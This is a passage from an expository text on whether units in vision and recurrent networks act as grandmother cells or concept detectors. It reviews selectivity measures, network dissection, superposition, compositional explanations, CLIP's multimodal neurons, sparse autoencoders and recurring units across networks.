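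Researchers can test whether units are sufficient to produce an object by forcing them on. Bau and colleagues did this with 20 door units in the church network, at one place in a picture at a time. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the wall around it. In the sky or on a tree, forcing the same units to the same activations produced almost nothing. Later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about the surroundings, so the units reliably produce doors only in the right context.

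## Are the detectors selective enough to be grandmother cells?

A network can rely on a unit that also responds to many things besides its concept, so ablation can't show whether the unit is a grandmother unit. Testing for that requires recording how the unit responds to everything else. Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, did this for AlexNet and found no grandmother units. They also concluded that convolutional networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, a stronger claim that depends on how one defines a detector. Bowers's group had earlier reported grandmother units in small networks trained to remember lists of words, and it is still unclear why those networks differ from AlexNet.

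### Five measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept only the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, so that its mistakes couldn't lower the scores. They compared several measures of selectivity on units in the last three hidden layers, conv5, fc6 and fc7. The table lists the main measures, with scores for unit 1199 of fc6, which responds strongly to Monarch butterflies.

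| Measure | Definition | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of the class activates the unit more than every other image does | No |
| Precision | Share of the unit's top 60 images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | Average activation for the class minus the average for all other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from outside the class | At most 0.05 |
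| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the threshold where this is highest | 0.82 |

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had used precision to identify object detectors, but with human raters where this test uses ImageNet's labels. Informedness combines recall, the share of images in the class that activate the unit above a threshold, with specificity, the share of all other images that fall below it. A grandmother unit would score 1 on informedness, and a unit that responded equally often to everything would score 0.

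None of the units had localist selectivity. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another Monarch unit, in fc7, so at least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92 percent of the Monarch images did. The unit had a precision of 0.97 and a class selectivity of 0.90, so it would have looked nearly perfect on either measure alone.

The class selectivity measure especially overstated how selective units were. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest class selectivity in any hidden layer, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among its top 100.

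These scores are so high because many units output zero for most images. The average for "all other images" is then close to zero, so nearly any class that includes some strong responses will stand out. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. The measure can also greatly understate selectivity. If a unit's activation is 0.9 for every member of a class and 0.8 for everything else, it separates the two perfectly, but its class selectivity is only 0.1/1.7, or 0.06. This weakens the ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, which ranked units by class selectivity, because some of the "selective" units that turned out to be unimportant may not have been very selective.

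### The Monarch butterfly unit

Of the 60 images that activate unit 1199 most, 59 show Monarchs, so by the precision test it is an excellent Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues object that these 59 are only 5 percent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the photographs. But even a perfect Monarch grandmother unit could fit only 60 of the 1,241 into its top 60, which weakens the objection.

The unit's other responses are better evidence of how selective it is. Its activations for Monarch images range from 0 to 95, with an average of 39, and 72 of those images (5.8 percent) don't activate it at all. It stays at zero for about 597,000 of the 721,536 images, so it is active for roughly one image in six. Only about 1 percent of the images that activate it show Monarchs.

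Recall at perfect precision is a harsh measure because a single odd image can greatly lower a unit's score. Unit 1199 can't score above 0.05 because one of its top 60 images shows something else. Gale and colleagues therefore also measured recall while allowing 5 percent of the images above the threshold to come from other categories, and the results were similar.

### Why most of a unit's responses can be wrong

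Gale and colleagues report that when the threshold for unit 1199 is set to maximise informedness, more than 99 percent of the images that activate it are not of Monarchs. The same is true of the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also responds to Monarchs. This proportion was at least 96 percent for every unit.

Gale and colleagues call this figure the false-alarm rate, but their methods section defines that term as the share of all non-members that pass the threshold. The difference matters a great deal when a class is rare, and Monarchs make up 0.17 percent of the images. Suppose a unit responds to 90 percent of Monarchs and 8 percent of everything else. Its informedness is 0.82, the same as unit 1199's. The share of its responses that are correct depends on how common Monarchs are, though they don't calculate this.

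| Share of images that show a Monarch | Share of the unit's responses that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.17% | 2% |

At the frequency of Monarchs in the study, the unit responds to about 1,117 Monarchs and 57,600 other images, so 98 percent of the images it responds to are not Monarchs. To bring that down to half, it could respond to only about one in 645 of the other images.

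(The published figure of over 99 percent seems slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9 percent of the other images can pass the threshold, or about 65,000. Even if all 1,241 Monarchs passed too, 98.1 percent of the responses would be wrong.)

The choice of threshold also contributes. Informedness gives equal weight to 1 percent of the Monarchs and 1 percent of everything else. Because there are 580 other images for every Monarch, missing one Monarch lowers the score as much as 580 false alarms, so the best threshold for a rare class will usually be lenient. At a threshold strict enough to select only the top 60 images, 98 percent of the images unit 1199 selects are Monarchs, but it misses nearly all the Monarchs in the dataset.

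Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable middle standard for an object detector, that at some threshold it should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Their main measures don't test this directly, because recall at 95 or 100 percent precision uses a very strict threshold and informedness uses a lenient one. A unit could score badly on both and still meet the standard at a threshold in between, although unit 1199's wide spread of activations makes it unlikely to do so.

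The study is also limited because it scored units only for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose that 100 of these classes, all of equal size, are breeds of dog, and that a unit responds to every dog and nothing else. As a beagle detector, it would have an informedness of 0.90, and 99 percent of its responses would be wrong. These are almost the figures reported for the best Monarch unit, yet this unit would be a perfect grandmother unit for dogs. Unit 1199 wouldn't be a grandmother unit even for a broader category, because it doesn't respond to all the Monarchs, but the study can't rule out grandmother units for categories that ImageNet doesn't label, such as dogs in general or wheels.

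### What the two groups are measuring

The airplane unit in VGG-16 has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy is 85.6 percent, but perhaps only one in 85 of its responses to ImageNet's photographs would be to an airplane. Bau and colleagues illustrated the unit with a plot of 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 others, and the two groups look well separated. A plot with ImageNet's proportions would show 499 other images for every airplane.

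Both descriptions of such a unit can be true. Balanced accuracy measures how well a unit separates airplanes from other things, regardless of how common airplanes are. Gale and colleagues asked whether someone who saw only the unit's response could conclude that the object was there. A grandmother unit has to pass their test, but a unit can fail it and still be very useful to the network. The imaginary Monarch unit is about 11 times as likely to respond to a Monarch as to another image. One response raises the probability of a Monarch only from 0.17 to 1.9 percent, but if three such units made their errors independently, a response from all three would raise it to about 71 percent. A distributed code can therefore work well even when nearly all of each unit's responses are to images without the object.

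The dissection researchers don't seem to have published a direct reply. Bau and colleagues' 2020 study came out about two months after the other group's paper and doesn't cite it, but it does report that a detector can miss its object. In the network that generates kitchens, one unit matches parts of windows, and a threshold on its activation predicts with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. The unit stayed inactive in some pictures with large windows, and Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can produce windows too.

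### Testing network dissection's bus detectors

Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors, taken from Zhou and colleagues' published results. They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus classes: school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. The test set had 100 images from each of the 1,000 classes, so 300 of its 100,000 images showed buses. Precision here is the share of buses among a unit's top 100 images.

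| Network | Bus detectors | Highest IoU | Precision of the unit with the highest IoU | Highest precision of any unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 0.15 | 0.45 and 0.53 (two units tied) | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

None of the 49 units reached the precision of 0.75 that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had required. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100 images, although its average activation was three times as high for buses as for other images. IoU was a poor guide to how these units would rank whole photographs.

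The best unit in VGG-16 looks more selective given how rare buses are. A random set of 100 images would usually contain no buses, but this unit's top 100 contained 53. Its average activation was 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. Still, it was active to some degree for 99 percent of the buses and 49 percent of the other images, so it was far less selective than a grandmother unit would be.

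The tests also count different things as errors. Network dissection scores the region where a unit is active, while Gale and colleagues scored whole images, each with a single label. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, network dissection would count a bus unit's response to the bus as correct, but Gale and colleagues' test would count it as a false alarm. Some of the units' errors may be of this kind, and checking the top images by eye would show how many.

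### Pictures made to activate a unit

Activation maximisation creates a picture that activates a unit, instead of searching photographs for the unit's strongest responses. Gale and colleagues used a generator network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. An algorithm adjusts the numbers over 200 steps to increase the unit's activation, while extra terms in its objective keep the pictures realistic and varied.

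For each unit, five or six paid volunteers looked at 100 pictures made for that unit, shown together, and said whether they could see a common object, animal or place. If they could, they named it. A shared colour, shape or texture didn't count. The test covered all 256 units of conv5, half of those in fc6, and nearly all the output units.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | Of these, units whose name matched the class of the top photograph |
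|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Only about 11 units in conv5 produced pictures in which most people saw an object, and the object usually didn't match the photograph that activated the unit most. Everyone saw dogs in the picture for one of these units. Its top photograph did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but its class selectivity was highest for "monitor".

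Each output unit stands for one category by design, yet about 40 percent of them fell short of the 80 percent mark, perhaps because some pictures were unclear. The test would therefore have missed some object units in the hidden layers too, but that can't explain the difference between 59 percent and 4 percent. Network dissection counts colour and texture units as concept detectors, so the test's exclusion of them matters more when comparing the two methods.

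### The superposition catastrophe

Gale and colleagues contrast AlexNet with recurrent networks, in which Bowers and others had found units that pass the strictest test. Their explanation starts from a weakness of distributed codes. Suppose four units represent four words with the following patterns:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 |
| cup | 1 0 1 0 |
| hat | 0 1 0 1 |

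Each pattern is clear on its own. But if a network has to represent "cat" and "dog" at the same time and adds their patterns, the result is 1 1 1 1, which is also the sum for "cup" and "hat". This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. Using one unit per word would avoid it, because "cat" and "dog" would each activate their own unit. A network that has to keep several things active at once might therefore learn grandmother units. AlexNet doesn't have to do this, because it classifies one image at a time.

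Bowers and three colleagues tested this idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, describes the experiments in detail. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units received a list of one, three, five or seven three-letter words, one word at a time, and then had to activate the output units for all of them together. The researchers called a hidden unit localist if its activations for one word or letter were separated from all its other activations by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. (This included some units that switched off for one item instead of on.)

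In the hardest 30-word version, where the networks learned lists of seven words, an average of 21 words had a localist unit. With a vocabulary of 300, words outnumbered hidden units, and no unit stood for a word, but some stood for letters. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had an average of six, and those trained on longer lists had 28.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, made the task harder by requiring the network to recall the words in the right order. They also tested whether it could recall new words made from the same letters. They trained it on 30 or 300 words, one at a time or in lists of up to nine.

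| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letters with a localist unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 of 30 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 of 30 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 of 30 |

One hidden unit's activation was close to 1 for every word containing "k" and close to 0 for every other word, including words the network had never seen. Five repetitions of the experiment gave the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 localist units in the last condition and none in the others.

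Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary kept a distributed code and resolved ambiguous blends by guessing the most likely familiar words, which made it fail on new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend for guessing to work, so the network learned letter units. To check whether the letter units had emerged only because the task was harder, they made learning single words harder by reducing the hidden layer to as few as 10 units. Training then took 10 million trials, compared with 100,000 for a hidden layer of 100 units, but no localist units appeared.

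They also removed the selective units one at a time, including some with a smaller separation. On average, this made the network fail on about a quarter of the words containing the unit's letter and on almost no others. Two units were selective for "i". Removing one made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing the other, which had a nearly perfect separation of 0.99, changed nothing. So even a unit that meets the strict definition of a grandmother unit may be dispensable.

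### An unsuccessful replication

Nicholas Martin, one of Gale's co-authors, later tried and failed to reproduce the 2014 results. None of the trained networks had a unit with a separation above 0.5, and networks trained on longer lists had no more selective units than those trained on single words. Selective units for both words and letters became rarer with the larger vocabulary.

The strongest evidence against the superposition argument came from LSTM networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what each unit stores and forgets. They correctly recalled 98 percent of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, compared with about 20 percent in the original study. Yet they had no letter units, even when Martin counted any separation, however small. A network can therefore keep seven words active together without grandmother units.

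Some selective units may not result from training. Untrained networks had about as many selective units as trained ones with the same type of starting weights, and one untrained unit had a separation of 0.498 for a word. Martin found that large starting weights make selective units more likely, and the weights in the 2014 study were unusually large. But this can't explain why the original networks developed more selective units when trained on longer lists.

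The replication wasn't exact, because networks with the original settings didn't learn in Martin's software. Martin also didn't repeat the 2015 experiment, in which localist units appeared in only one of four conditions. The superposition catastrophe may well push some networks towards grandmother units, but others evidently learn different solutions.

There are also simpler reasons why AlexNet might lack them. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that their recurrent networks were very small in comparison, so size could explain the difference. Their inputs were also much simpler. In the 2015 study, each letter had its own input unit, so a hidden unit for "k" only had to copy one of 30 inputs. A Monarch unit has to work from about 150,000 pixel values, and no two photographs of Monarchs are the same.

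### Localist units without memory

Networks can also learn localist units when they process one item at a time. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. All members of a class had ones in the same block of 50 positions, and the other positions were random. Most experiments used 500 strings, and every network learned to classify all of them correctly.

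The researchers counted a hidden unit as localist if a gap of more than 0.05 separated its activations for one class from those for all others, a much smaller gap than the 0.5 used for the recurrent networks. Usually between 0 and 10 percent of the hidden units qualified. This can't be due to chance, because the probability that all 50 members of a given class would come first in a random ordering of 500 strings is about 4 in 10⁷⁰.

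Localist units were more common when there were fewer training examples and when the random part of each string contained fewer ones. Their number fell as the researchers randomly changed ones in the shared block to zeros, and none were left when about 40 percent of the block had changed. This dependence on a shared block may help explain why AlexNet has no localist units, since the photographs in a class have no fixed set of pixels in common.

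Heavy dropout increased the number of localist units, as the researchers found by training between 220 and 310 networks at each level.

| Units dropped during training | Average number of localist units | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

They suggest that duplicate localist units protect against this kind of damage. If a class depends on one unit and 20 percent of units are dropped, the network keeps all the information about that class 80 percent of the time, whereas a fully distributed code loses some every time. But the average hardly changed at dropout levels up to 50 percent, the range researchers normally use. In AlexNet, adding dropout to conv5 had the opposite effect and left far fewer interpretable units, so the result from these small networks may not apply to larger ones.

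The form of the output also affected how many localist units appeared. In most of the experiments, each class had a distributed output pattern across 50 units. When the researchers gave each class its own output unit, as in AlexNet, very few localist units appeared in the hidden layer. They therefore expected localist units to be rare in the last hidden layer of a deep network and more likely in the middle and higher layers before it. The later search of AlexNet found none in fc7, the last hidden layer, but also none in conv5 or fc6.

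## Does one unit stand for one concept?

Network dissection compares one unit with one concept at a time and keeps only the best match, so it can't detect a concept that several units represent together, or a second concept that makes the same unit respond. Both cases are common. Researchers have also found directions in a layer that match a wider range of concepts than its units do, which weakens the case for studying individual units.

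### One concept, many units

Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, matches each concept to a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. It starts from the same masks as network dissection, so each unit is either active (1) or inactive (0) at each position. For every concept, Net2Vec learns one weight per unit and computes

σ( Σ *w*ₖ *M*ₖ(*x*) )

where *M*ₖ(*x*) is the mask of unit *k* at position *x*, *w*ₖ is its weight, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A positive sum gives a value above 0.5, which counts as detecting the concept. Training adjusts the weights until the detected areas fit the outlines that people drew.

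Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels. One unit is active on 300 pixels of lampshade and 100 pixels of bright window, so its IoU with lamps is 300/1,100, or 0.27. A second unit is active on 250 pixels of lamp base and 50 pixels of table leg, for an IoU of 0.24. A third unit responds to windows. A weighted sum of the three, with weights of 1, 1 and −2, covers 550 lamp pixels and cancels the windows, leaving only the table legs as false positives. Its IoU is 550/1,050, or 0.52.

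Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several units, and that combinations of units described a concept better than single units did. Many units also helped to encode several concepts.

Part of the gain in IoU is automatic. A combination can always put all its weight on the best unit, so it shouldn't do worse than that unit on the training images. A combination can also cover more area, up to 5 percent of positions for ten units, which raises the cap on IoU for large concepts such as sky. The cap doesn't affect the filter counts by Agrawal and colleagues, who used no masks and still found that most classes needed dozens of AlexNet's filters.

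Net2Vec also learns its weights from human labels. A combination of units that matches a concept well shows that the layer contains information about that concept, but the network's later layers may combine the units differently.

### One unit, many concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) asked the opposite question: what combination of concepts best describes one unit? They joined Broden's labels into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labeled water or river but not blue. They scored each formula by its IoU with the unit's mask, as network dissection does for single labels.

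Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the logical formula that best described each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes, drawing on 1,105 concepts. Joining two concepts with OR already gives about 610,000 formulas, so testing every longer one was impractical. They used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best formula, and develops a search guaranteed to find it.

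The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single label to 0.099 with up to ten. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, not just bullrings.

Some increase in IoU was inevitable, because a search over formulas of up to ten labels includes all the single labels. Longer formulas also have more chances to fit accidental overlaps. Running the same search on randomly rotated axes would show how much of the gain is due to chance. An average IoU of 0.099 is still low, since the unit and its formula share only about a tenth of the total area they cover.

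Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas. They judged 40 of them (31 percent) to be polysemantic, meaning that the units responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things related in meaning | 50 | Towers |
| Things that only look alike | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
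| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |

Their appendix lists units in numerical order, so the examples there aren't hand-picked. Unit 12 responds to dining tables and fire escapes, unit 16 to indoor sports halls and windmills, and unit 21 to bookcases and fire stations. The best single label for unit 16 has an IoU of only 0.031, which is too low for network dissection to count the unit as a detector, although its ten-label formula reaches 0.112.

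The 31 percent depends on what the inspectors noticed. An inspector who missed the vertical rails shared by cradles, buses and fire escapes would have called that unit polysemantic. Similarly, unit 21 may respond to rows of rectangles, which are found in both a fire station's garage doors and a full bookcase. The formulas also describe only the strongest 0.5 percent of each unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to several ranges of activation to cover more of a unit's behaviour.

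Mixed responses can affect the network's answers. One unit that contributes strongly to the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit failed on other networks, so the mixture seems to be an accident of this one. But making the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many networks, which suggests that they learned the same bias from the training photographs.

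### Spider-Man and spiders

The artificial units most like the human "Halle Berry" neuron come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined a version of CLIP whose image network is a ResNet. Unit 244 of its penultimate layer responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, they chose a unit from the older network Inception v1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

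CLIP's training may explain the difference. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and a poster with his name on it all tend to have captions that mention him, so representing them similarly helps CLIP match images with captions. Connecting a costume with a written name would help a network much less if it were trained only to name the objects in photographs.

OpenAI's announcement post, *multimodal neurons*, calls one unit the "Spider-Man" neuron and stresses its resemblance to the Halle Berry neuron. But the unit also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons, so "spider" would be an equally good name. By Coltheart's distinction, a unit that responds to anything related to spiders would be a gnostic unit, not a grandmother cell.

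Goh and colleagues found no exact Jennifer Aniston unit, but they did find a unit for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. This is similar to the human result, since the Aniston neuron recorded in a human patient also responded to her co-star. Both the unit and the neuron respond to things that people associate with each other, even if those things don't look alike.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) describes CLIP's multimodal units as an extreme form of polysemanticity. That seems wrong for a unit that responds to one person's face and name. The images look very different but have the same subject, so the unit is more specific in meaning than an ordinary face unit. "Polysemantic" fits better when a unit responds to unrelated subjects, such as sports halls and windmills.

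### Three features in two units

A network may mix unrelated concepts in one unit because it represents more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. (It is a different idea from the superposition catastrophe.)

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B. A lamp activates A, a wheel activates B, and a dog activates both. To detect each feature, a later unit computes a weighted sum of A and B and replaces negative results with zero.

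| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Lamp reading (A − B) | Wheel reading (B − A) | Dog reading (A + B − 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dog | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lamp and wheel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When only one feature is present, the two units represent all three without error. But as the last row shows, a lamp next to a wheel produces the same activations as a dog. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of images, a lamp and a wheel appear together in about one image in 10,000. A network that kept one unit for lamps and one for wheels could not represent dogs, and would miss them in about 100 images out of 10,000. Superposition therefore causes fewer errors when features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied this trade-off in small networks.

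With more features than units, some units must be polysemantic. Each of the three features must activate at least one of the two units, so at least one unit must respond to two features. In the example, both units do. Unit A responds to lamps and dogs, which are unrelated. The reading A − B responds to lamps alone, but it doesn't lie along either unit's axis, so searching single units would never find it.

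Finding polysemantic units doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Gupta and Kumar note that noise during training, or a penalty on large activations, can also produce them in networks that have enough units for every concept. To measure how polysemantic the units of a 50-layer ResNet were, they took the 50 image patches that activated each unit most, used CLIP to sort each unit's patches into two to five groups, and scored how distinct and nameable the groups were. Units in the last group of layers scored much higher than those in the group before.

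The patch experiments are that study's best evidence. Replacing the most active part of an image with a patch from one of a unit's groups raised the unit's activation more than control patches did. The score is less convincing. One of its three parts compares the clustering of the patches with that of randomly rotated copies, but rotation preserves the distances between patches, so the copies should cluster just as well. The score is also higher for groups that are easy to name. Units in earlier layers may respond to several unrelated textures and still score low because those textures have no names.

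### Directions that cover more concepts

If superposition is common, a layer should contain directions that match concepts better than its units do. The rotation test was unlikely to find them because it tried only random directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) searched for them systematically, without using concept labels, in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*.

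The method gives each direction a threshold, and an image patch belongs to a direction if its activations exceed that threshold. Since a patch usually shows only a few things, training pushes each patch to belong to only a few directions. Training also uses the network's later layers, adjusting the directions so that the network's prediction is uncertain for patches near a threshold.

Each concept gets two directions, one for reading it and one for writing it. The two-unit example shows why they can differ. A lamp activates only A, so the network writes lamps along A. But dogs also activate A, so the network has to read lamps along A − B. To estimate the writing direction, Doumanoglou and colleagues measure how each unit's activation varies with the value along the reading direction.

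They learned 512 directions in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, matching the layer's number of units, then labelled both the directions and the units with network dissection at its usual cut-off. For comparison, they tested principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

| | Units | Learned directions | PCA |
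|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detectors | 414 | 407 | 180 |
| Different concepts | 204 | 269 | 63 |
| Of these, objects | 43 | 66 | 13 |
| Of these, scenes | 135 | 165 | 15 |
| Average precision of a detector | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average recall of a detector | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The learned directions did not produce more detectors than the units, but they covered about a third more concepts, and the patches they picked out were more often correct. PCA did much worse than the units. Like the rotation test, these results suggest that the units' axes are better than most alternatives but not the best available.

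The learned directions had no better recall than the units. On average, both missed about 80 percent of the patches that contained their concept, so the learned directions aren't grandmother cells either.

The advantage also varied between networks. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, precision was 0.58 for the units and 0.61 to 0.62 for the learned directions, and the two covered a similar variety of concepts. The gains were much larger in an Inception network and an EfficientNet. The comparison slightly favours the learned directions in every network, because the method learned them from Broden's images, without using its labels, while the units came from training on other photographs.

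Moving activations along a learned direction usually had a slightly less consistent effect on the network's answers than moving them along a unit's axis. In the ResNet-18, the average effect on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.63 for the learned directions and 0.69 for the units. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction for one clear concept affects only a few classes, while a mixed one affects many. In the VGG16, however, the learned directions had slightly more influence than the units.

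These results matter for Freiesleben's argument against concepts in single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. The part can combine several variables, so a direction could qualify where no unit does. The learned directions meet both conditions only roughly, because their recall is low.

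### Sparse autoencoders

Doumanoglou and colleagues learned at most as many directions as the layer had units. Superposition implies that there should be more features than that. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by translating a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructing the activations from that list. In one common version,

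*z* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*), and *x*′ = *W*₂*z* + *c*

where *x* is the list of activations and *z* the longer list of features. TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts the weights and constants to make *x*′ as close as possible to *x*. In the two-unit example, an ideal sparse autoencoder with *K* = 1 would turn A and B into three features, for lamps, wheels and dogs.

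In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand such features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of applying convolutional filters. Each autoencoder produced ten times as many features as the studied layer had units, or 7,680 features for most models, and kept 38 active per patch.

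Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and an artificial image made to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. A click on a place with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active place scored 100. Other trials asked participants to describe the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

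| Model | Training | Median score for location |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled classes | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled classes | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with texts | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with texts | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 |

People did much better than chance at predicting where the features of all six models would respond. The four newer, more general models scored below the ViT-B of the same size, which was trained on labelled classes. Network dissection had given a similar result for convolutional networks, since those trained on labels had more object detectors. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how understandable its features were, but features that responded in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand.

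Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. A feature that feels easy to interpret may therefore be hard to predict.

Colin and colleagues tested only the three features most important to the model's answer for each of 559 images, so randomly chosen features might score worse. Their main comparison includes no plain units, so it doesn't measure how much the sparse autoencoders helped. Earlier studies did test plain units, by asking people which of two new images would activate a unit, but Colin and colleagues found a flaw in that method. When they replaced the informative example images for a ResNet-50's units with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60 percent of the time, apparently by ruling out what the unit did not respond to.

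Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee one concept per feature. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained them on three models, including a convolutional version of DINOv3. One feature learned from that model responded most to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure whether a feature stands for one thing. A popular method uses a model such as CLIP to rate the similarity of the images that activate a feature. But Filus and Pokuciński found that the result depends heavily on which model is used. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between any two images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3, so CLIP makes almost any set of images look coherent. Filus and Pokuciński instead compare which other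 features each pair of images activates. If two images activate ten features each and have six in common, they activate 14 different features, and the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. This avoids relying on a second model, but it assumes that the rest of the autoencoder's features are good enough to describe the images.

### Units that recur across networks

Even if many units are polysemantic, some may still stand for one concept. Researchers can look for these without labels by comparing separately trained networks. If two networks each devote a unit to the same feature, those units should respond alike, whereas units that mix features probably mix them differently in each network.

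Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, call such recurring units "Rosetta Neurons". They gave two networks the same images and calculated the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other, over all positions in all images. Two units matched if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. For example, if unit 5 in the first network correlates best with unit 80 in the second, but unit 80 correlates better with unit 12 in the first, 5 and 80 are not a match.

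The vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and from 40,000 to 600,000 units. In each comparison, one network generated images and the other analysed them. The number of matches grew with the number of units, *N*, roughly as *N*^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many matches, so the share of units that match is about a third as large. Language models followed the same pattern.

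The growth in matches with network size depends on what the networks learned, and having more candidates in larger networks does not explain it alone. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent growth with size, and the trend disappeared in trained networks when the researchers misaligned the inputs. The number of matches is still somewhat inflated, because two units can be each other's closest counterparts without being very similar.

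To measure selectivity in vision, Dravid and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each unit reflected one coherent visual feature. In larger networks, a higher share of recurring units passed this test, and a lower share of the others did. They treat this as indirect evidence. The test also considers only a unit's strongest responses, which is a familiar weakness of this approach.

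Their explanation is that a network has a limited budget for keeping features separate. They rank features by importance, and assume that the feature of rank *r* has importance *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let *s*ᵣ measure how strongly that feature stands out in its best unit from whatever else the unit represents. The network then maximises

Σ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s*ᵣ)

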